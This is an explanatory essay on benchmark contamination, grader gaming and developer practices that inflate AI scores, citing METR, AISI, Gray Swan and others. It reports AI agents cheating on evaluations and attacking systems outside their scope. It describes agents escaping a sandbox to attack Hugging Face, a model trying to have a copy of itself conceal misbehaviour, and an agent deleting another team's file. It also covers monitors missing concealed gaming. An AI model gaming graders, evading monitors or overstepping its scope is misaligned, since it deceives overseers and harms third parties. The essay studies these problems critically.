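A model can also answer BrowseComp questions from memory when it is supposed to search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions with no tools, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model that remembers an answer may still search for it properly. Even so, memory could affect far more of the benchmark than the 11 problems on which Opus 4.6 used leaked materials.

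The same paper introduces 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both tests. The new questions will lose this advantage once the facts enter the training data of later models.

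## Satisfying the grader without solving the task

Grader gaming is when an agent gets the grader to mark an attempt as a success without doing what the task requires. Researchers often call it reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning.

A new, secret benchmark avoids most leaks, but models can still game it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models game benchmarks spontaneously, without overfitting. It sorts the flaws behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns and provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

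### Gaming, invention, error and misreading

Suppose a company asks an agent to double the speed of a program that sorts customer records. The grader times the new program and checks its output on a sample of records. All four attempts in this table pass.

| | What the agent does | Did it do the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Grader gaming | It gets the grader to record a fast run, although the program is no faster. | No |
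| Creative solution | It notices that the records always arrive nearly sorted and switches to a method that takes advantage of this. | Yes |
| Honest error | Its faster program mishandles records without a date, and the sample has none. | No |
| Misread instruction | It saves time by dropping a column that it wrongly takes to be optional, and the grader ignores that column. | No |

A surprising method is legitimate if the result does what the task required. Graders sometimes mark such solutions wrong, as one did when Opus 4.5 found a better way to book a flight than the benchmark's makers had expected.

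The other three attempts inflate the score equally but need different remedies. A clearer instruction would prevent the misreading, and a more varied sample would catch the error, but neither would reliably stop an agent that looks for whatever the grader fails to check. A fairly thorough grader will catch most honest errors, since they can occur anywhere in the work, but it may miss a lot of gaming, which is concentrated in the parts it doesn't check.

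To tell gaming from the other two, an evaluator can ask what the agent would have done if the grader had no gap. The agent that misread its instructions would still have dropped the column, but the one that gamed the timing would have had to do something else.

A model's own statements can also help show whether it misread its instructions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argued that the models it tested had not misread their instructions, because they showed that they knew users did not want this behaviour and disavowed it when asked.

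### Two definitions of cheating

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both call this behaviour cheating but define it differently. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says a model cheats if it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task rules out, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that pursues a goal through a shortcut or workaround the task should not allow.

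METR's definition of cheating focuses on how the model raised its score, while AISI's focuses on what the model did. An agent that attacks a computer outside its assigned system and gains nothing has plainly cheated under AISI's definition. It fits METR's wording less well because its performance didn't improve, although METR also mentions cheating attempts. An agent that exploits a scoring bug no rule mentions clearly fits METR's definition, but under AISI's, someone has to decide whether the action was out of scope.

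Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Both are broader than grader gaming, because they also cover agents that look up the solution. In one of METR's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it found material that gave the expected answer, which is answer leakage.

### The 50% time horizon

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent usually works several times faster than that.

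The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, an agent with a horizon of 8 hours has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

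These are averages over tasks that can differ greatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. They normally score a run as a failure if it involved cheating.

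### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, so it calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
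| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an ordinary leading model or one far better than the rest therefore depends on the scoring rule.

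An invented example shows how a few runs can make such a difference. An agent attempts tasks of three lengths, ten times each.

| Human time | Honest successes | Cheated runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Fitting the curve gives a horizon of 8 hours if the cheated runs count as failures, about 14 hours if the evaluator discards them, and about 98 hours if they count as successes. Only 6 of the 30 runs involved cheating, yet the way they are counted can change the estimate by a factor of 12. Counting them as successes gives success rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, which fall so slowly that the curve doesn't reach 50% until tasks are three times as long as the longest one the agent attempted.

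Something similar probably happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the cheating must have affected the part of the curve that matters most for a strong model.

### What each rule assumes

Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Let s be the share of runs that are honest successes, c the share that involve cheating, and u the chance that a cheated run would have succeeded honestly. Then

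honest success rate = s + c · u

Counting cheated runs as failures sets u to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Discarding them sets u to s/(1 − c), the success rate in the runs without cheating. For the 32-hour tasks in the example, the honest success rate is 20% under the first rule, 60% under the second and 33% under the third.

Setting u to 0 is often too harsh. In Dreadnode's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 had more than twice as many clean passes once it was told to solve the tasks legitimately. Setting u to 1 is too generous if models cheat because they are stuck. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve honestly, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert.

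Discarding the cheated runs assumes that a model is as likely to cheat when it is close to a solution as when it is stuck. It also leaves little data for fitting the curve on long tasks. The upper end of METR's interval under this rule is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Some purposes don't require knowing u. A company that wants to hand over its programming to an agent may only need to know how often the agent will do the job as instructed. In that case a cheated run counts as a failure, even if the agent could have solved the task without cheating.

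METR, by contrast, was partly trying to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough to be dangerous, for example by automating AI research. Underestimating a model is the more worrying mistake in a safety evaluation, so counting cheating as failure is the most lenient choice there, even though it seems strict on a leaderboard.

### Why METR accepted none of the estimates

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Even with better detection, METR would still have to choose which rule to use for scoring the cheating it found. Any successful cheating it missed would inflate all three estimates, because each rule would count it as an honest success.

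The test also had too few long tasks. METR's January 2026 revision expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Both of the higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that limit, as is much of the interval around the lowest one.

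Even without cheating, time horizons are imprecise. In a METR note of January 2026, one of the method's main authors put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. More runs of the same kind would narrow that interval, but they would not show what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done honestly on tasks where it kept cheating.

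METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, though gaming could have raised those other scores too. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

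Measurement has since become harder, according to METR's November update on how well models can do AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Cheating is one possible reason, but there were also fewer tasks left that strong models could not do.

### AISI's study of five models

In July 2026 AISI published a study of how often models try to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while keeping to a set scope and rules. Nobody prompted them to cheat. An AI monitor read each transcript and labelled the run and its individual actions. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cases it missed by using ones that people had identified.

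The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

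The rates also don't measure how much cheating raised scores, because they include all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, those results contain no successful cheats. In many of the attempts, the models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task rather than gaming the grader.

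AISI found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating, and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. Five models from two developers are too few to rule out a link, but the results are evidence against the idea that more capable models always cheat more.

When AISI asked the models about what they had done, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a misunderstanding or an excuse. METR reported a clearer pattern in 2025, when models disavowed cheating if asked. AISI's results make self-reports a poor way to distinguish gaming from misreading the rules.

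The models' written reasoning did not settle the matter. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides case by case whether to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Such cases are good evidence against a misreading, but an evaluator who counted only these would miss most of the cheating.

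### Gray Swan's comparison

A comparison published in December 2026 found much larger differences between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, ran the models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
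| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck. Small differences mean much less, because a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4% if all scenarios count equally. Repeating a scenario five times shows how consistently a model behaves there, but gives little evidence of how it would behave in a new one. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

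Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Such behaviour would not necessarily raise a benchmark score. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is a good reason to read that model's transcripts before trusting its scores, but it doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of its passes on ordinary benchmarks are false.

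### Does gaming a grader prove ability?

A gamed pass does not necessarily show as much ability as an honest one, though gaming a grader can take skill. An agent may have to work out how the test operates, find a weakness and write code that exploits it, and a weak model might be unable to do any of this.

Skill at exploiting gaps in a grader is usually not the skill the test is meant to measure. The effort needed depends on the gap, and may be much the same whether the task would take a person one hour or thirty. An agent that passes a thirty-hour task this way has not shown that it can plan and carry out thirty hours of work.

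This particularly undermines METR's highest estimate, 270 hours, which compares a model that cheated with people who solved the tasks as instructed. If those people had been free to exploit the same gaps, they might have finished some of the longest tasks in an hour.

If models that lack the ability being tested game the grader more often than models that have it, a gamed pass is evidence that a model lacks the ability, just as copying in an exam suggests that a student doesn't know the answers.

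Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because breaking into systems is close to what the test measures. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the grader. This incident is better evidence of whether agents can attack real systems than many benchmark scores are, though how much it shows depends on how hard the weakness was to find. An evaluator should still report it as a finding about attacks on real systems and not count it toward the benchmark tasks solved.

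### When the detected rate falls

The detected rate of gaming is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of cases the evaluator catches. Suppose the detected rate falls from 12% to 4%. If the evaluator catches 80% of cases both times, the true rate has fallen from 15% to 5%. But the true rate could also have stayed at 15% while the share caught fell from 80% to 27%.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection. It has some grounds for this concern. OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reason about being tested.

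Developers can train models to game less, so a fall in the rate of detected gaming is some evidence that they have succeeded. If an evaluator treated every fall as a sign of better concealment, no result could reassure her. But a fall is weaker evidence when the model's training has rewarded hiding the behaviour. METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

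The rate can also fall because the test changed. METR's January revision altered or removed some tasks because they were easy to game, and METR warns that the exact wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. Tests also differ in the shortcuts they offer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and the lowest exploit rate was 0%. A model with that rate might still take other shortcuts.

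Results for OpenAI's Astra models show how hard it is to establish a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. Two months earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have improved its training between the two versions, but the two rates also measure different behaviour under different conditions, because AISI simulated cybersecurity tests with the model's protective filters switched off.

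To find out whether gaming has really fallen, evaluators need to know how much of it they miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on programming problems and checked them against human review. An AI judge worked very well when the gaming was unambiguous, and extra hidden tests added little. This result does not show how well a judge would catch a newer model that disguises its gaming.

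Evaluators therefore have to measure the miss rate again for each new generation of models, using cases they have confirmed by other means. Tasks with no honest solution can supply such cases, because any pass on them needs another explanation. METR adds that outside testers cannot determine before a model's release whether training has taught it to evade monitoring, since that requires deep access to the developer's systems.

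## How developers' choices raise scores

Even if a model never games a grader, its score can be too high because its developer chooses what to train it on, which version to release and which results to publish.

| Developer's choice | Example | Does it leak answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | The training data include the test questions, perhaps reworded. | Yes |
| Training on the type of task | The model practises on other multiple-choice science questions. | No |
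| Choosing among versions by test score | The developer tests ten versions and releases the one that scores highest. | Slightly |
| Choosing what to publish | The developer leaves out a benchmark on which the model did badly. | No |

The third choice leaks a little information about the answers with each score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated scoring on the same held-out test as one of three ways information about a test can reach a model. One comparison reveals almost nothing about any particular answer, but a developer who runs thousands of experiments and keeps the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the model to that test.

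### Practising the type of task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the second choice, which they don't regard as malpractice. Some developers make this choice by, for example, mixing question-and-answer exercises into the first stage of training, or picking the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores.

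The researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU, the broad test of academic subjects, and GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then prepared every model in the same way, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them on each test fell to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also measured how far the best scores for a given amount of computing power had risen since November 2023. After the preparation, about a sixth of that progress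 remained on MMLU and about a fifth on GSM8K.

The newer models' lead on MMLU depended on the question format, so memorised test items probably don't explain it. MMLU normally lists four lettered options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models had no clear lead on two other benchmarks that normally use this second format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote those benchmarks with lettered options. They had apparently become better at answering lettered multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge.

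The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, since 600,000 practice problems may teach some mathematics as well as the format. The comparison also holds the computing power used in training fixed, so it excludes any progress that came from using more. Some of the newer models needed much less computation to run. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters.

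Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to models that developers had trained further to reason. They prepared each model with one worked example, then with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's questions. The reinforcement learning didn't use the official answers, but rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this preparation, the further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept a consistent lead.

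Some of the base model's improvement may have come from recall. One of the benchmarks was MATH-500, which Qwen2.5-Math had probably memorised, and even random rewards raise the model's score on it. Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern in Llama models, so recall is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Is practice cheating or learning?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the task to training at altitude. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think forbidding developers from practising for benchmarks would be equally futile, and propose giving every model the same practice instead.

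Studies of SAT coaching have generally found modest average gains, usually no more than a few dozen points on a 1,600-point scale. Most students already know how a multiple-choice test works before they pay for coaching. Some older language models evidently could not handle the format before practice, because their benchmark scores started at chance and then rose by more than ten points.

The size of the gain does not show whether it reflects learning. A pupil who practises past papers may learn to solve quadratic equations, which she can then do outside the exam, or she may learn only that this examiner's longest option is usually correct, which raises her score without improving her mathematics. An evaluator can tell the two apart by testing her in a different format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with MMLU.

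Too little preparation can also make a score misleading. Wang and Heckel tested base models on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which a model diagnoses patients from their history, examinations and laboratory results. The models did badly at first, but after the same kind of preparation they were about as accurate as human doctors. The second score shows how good a model could become, which matters to a hospital that plans to train it further, but a hospital that will use the model as delivered needs the first score.

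### The best of ten versions

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, tests each once and publishes the highest score. Each score is the model's true level, μ, plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The standard error, σ, measures how large such errors typically are. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then on average

highest of ten scores = μ + 1.54σ

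Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a 400-question test and publishes only the best score. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points, so the best of the ten will be about 73.5% on average. The chance that all ten versions score below 70% is about one in a thousand, so the published score is almost certainly too high.

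More versions increase the effect, but slowly. The multiplier is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The gain is smaller if the versions share some of their luck. For example, an unusually easy set of questions raises all ten scores without widening the gaps between them.

In practice, some versions are better than others. If their true levels vary with standard deviation τ, and chance adds an error with standard deviation σ to each score, the highest of ten scores will on average exceed the versions' mean true level by 1.54√(τ² + σ²). A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead will be real, so when τ and σ are equal, half of it is luck.

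### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies privately tested several unnamed versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

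To measure the effect of multiple entries, researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated private testing but report the result inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

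LMArena, which runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. By its analysis, 50 private tests raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

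The operators seem to be right about the size of the effect. The margins of error on those two scores were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Luck alone would add about 17 points to the top score among ten equally good versions, and 22 among 27. To gain 100 points from ten versions, a developer would need their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Nearly all of that variation would reflect real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

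But 17 points was enough to pass four other models. New votes also remove the lucky gain only gradually if they are added to the old ones. A score based on 2,000 votes from before the developer chose a version and 2,000 from after keeps about half the gain. LMArena has said that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

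If a developer tailors a model to the Arena's voters, new votes cannot correct its score, because new voters will like it too. Companies with more models in the Arena also collect more user prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with real voters.

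### Choosing results and settings

Test settings can affect a score more than the choice of version. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model from a German consortium. Soofi S first scored 9.8% on Minerva-500, a test of competition mathematics, because the test software cut off its solutions at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens. When the developers removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, it scored 79.4%. They also retested every rival with the new settings, and Nemotron 3 Nano rose from 5.6% to 64.0%. If they had corrected only their own model's score, it would have appeared to lead Nemotron 3 Nano by more than 70 points.

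Some developers also publish scores that nobody else can check. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark but did not describe how it built the benchmark or give results for other companies' models.

Developers seem to report their scores on public benchmarks more reliably. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a widely used part of the science benchmark GPQA, with scores from its own test runs. Most matched closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. This is good evidence of accurate reporting, but the comparison can't show whether a developer trained a model on the questions, because that would inflate Epoch's results too.

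### Reworded GPQA questions and the Cursor codebase

The developers of Soofi S meant to train it on the types of task found in benchmarks, but they accidentally trained it on test questions too. One of their datasets was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. GPQA has no practice questions, but its test questions are in a single file with the default label "train", and the developers' program selected files by label. The model therefore trained on reworded GPQA questions, including those in GPQA Diamond.

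Outsiders found the questions in the published dataset shortly after the model's release. In a revised report in July 2026, Droste and colleagues disclosed the mistake, removed the GPQA scores and recalculated every model's average without them. If they had kept the dataset private, as most companies do, outsiders could not have found the questions by reading it.

The scores had shown no sign of the leak. Later in training, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose by 18.3 points. The 11-point rise does not measure the effect of the leak, because the model was improving on other tests too. The developers now check each file against an approved list and search the training data for word sequences from their tests. The list should prevent a repeat, but the search alone might well have missed these questions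 because they had been reworded.

A second case that month involved a benchmark whose owner had helped to train the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, and was releasing Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor. Cursor runs its own test of coding agents, CursorBench. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of its codebase. It said this gave the model an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench, so it left that benchmark out of the post. However, a chart caption on Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, listed CursorBench among the model's results.

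A model that has seen a codebase has less to work out if the test's tasks involve that code, even though the codebase is not an answer key. Cursor said it had removed the data for future models and was updating the benchmark. It has since reported a score of 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that nobody had publicly disclosed OpenAI's funding until the day of that announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

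Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. In a reply to the LessWrong post, an Epoch employee said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

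OpenAI had access to the problems, and Epoch disclosed this late. No evidence emerged in the dispute that OpenAI had trained o3 on them. Some commenters worried that OpenAI could still have used them to compare versions of its models, which a promise not to train on them would not prevent. OpenAI staff denied using them to guide o3's development.

Epoch AI has since compared later models' results on FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their results on problems whose solutions it lacks. It reports the results in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

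| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results, and neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the 95% interval for the 10-point difference is wide, from about −5 to +25. An advantage of several points is therefore still possible in those tiers, though the Tier 4 difference was in the opposite direction. These results don't show how OpenAI used the problems when developing o3.

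### What Goodhart's law does not imply

Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. A popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

One such regularity is the 98.6% correlation that Singh and colleagues cite between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena scores. If developers start training models to do well on ArenaHard, its scores may rise more than voters' opinions of the models do, and the correlation may weaken.

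Selecting models by their benchmark scores can raise their true ability as well as their scores, because whenever the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, on average. The popular version of Goodhart's law leaves out his qualification that a regularity will "tend to" collapse, and people sometimes wrongly infer that a targeted benchmark measures nothing.

The law also doesn't imply that anyone cheated, since honest practice can weaken the link between score and ability too. It doesn't predict how much the link will weaken, and the amount varied even among the models that Wang and Heckel compared.

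## Tests that separate solving from the other routes

To guard against leaks, test designers have used questions written after a model was trained, which it cannot have memorized, and questions kept from its developer, who cannot tune the model to them. They have other methods for dealing with clues, guessing and grader gaming. Each method has drawbacks and leaves some ways to get right answers without solving the problems.

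### Items newer than the model

Human contests regularly produce new problems. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held that year. AIMS's *MathArena* entry in a Stanford database now lists 1,734 items.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies the same idea to programming. It groups contest problems by release date, so an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its training cutoff. On problems from the site LeetCode, one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems released after August 2023. GPT-4o did worse on problems released from November 2023, its official cutoff. If the problems had become harder, both models' scores would probably have dropped in the same month. On problems from another site, AtCoder, scores stayed fairly level, so old problems do not always give a model an advantage.

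The best models also do well on recent problems. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered about 90% of MathArena's latest final-answer questions. These questions come from recent research papers, so the model is unlikely to have memorized many of them.

But a new item can still resemble an old one. Suppose a contest asks for the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶. The training data may well include the same question about 7¹⁹⁹⁹, with an explanation that the last digits of powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. A model that has learned this can answer 9 without having to find a method.

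Fresh tests also tend to be small. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems a year, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets a score with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Contests vary in difficulty, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. The problems soon stop being fresh, as their solutions appear online and in the training data of later models.

### Private items

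A private test can stay useful longer because its holder publishes the scores but not the questions. The holder may be a university group, a research organisation such as Epoch AI or a government body. The questions stay secret only if everyone who has a copy protects them, and OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems.

Running the test can also expose its questions. Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, so the developer receives every question. It doesn't receive the reference answers, but it could work them out and train on them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by getting the developer to agree not to keep the data, but they usually have to trust the developer to honour the agreement.

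Some benchmark makers plan to use problems that are both secret and new. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) promised at least 40 new secret problems every six months, starting in November 2026. They plan to publish overall scores and types of error, but never which secret problems a model solved.

Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking the quality of its questions. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and it could audit them because they were public. A private test with as many faults might go uncorrected for years. As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators share transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest secret. Evaluators can also publish their test settings and explain how they looked for cheating.

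Shared transcripts have already been useful. SWE-bench publishes logs of the attempts on its leaderboard. After people discovered that agents could find fixes in a project's edit history, they used these logs to assess how much this had affected the results. CAISI, which had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without.

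### Unfamiliar programming languages

EsoLang-Bench tries to stop models from relying on memorised solutions by changing the programming language they must use. Leading models can easily solve its 80 short problems in Python, but the benchmark requires answers in one of five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, a Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, but 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, so models have few solutions to memorise.

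The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the error messages. Every model scored zero on Whitespace.

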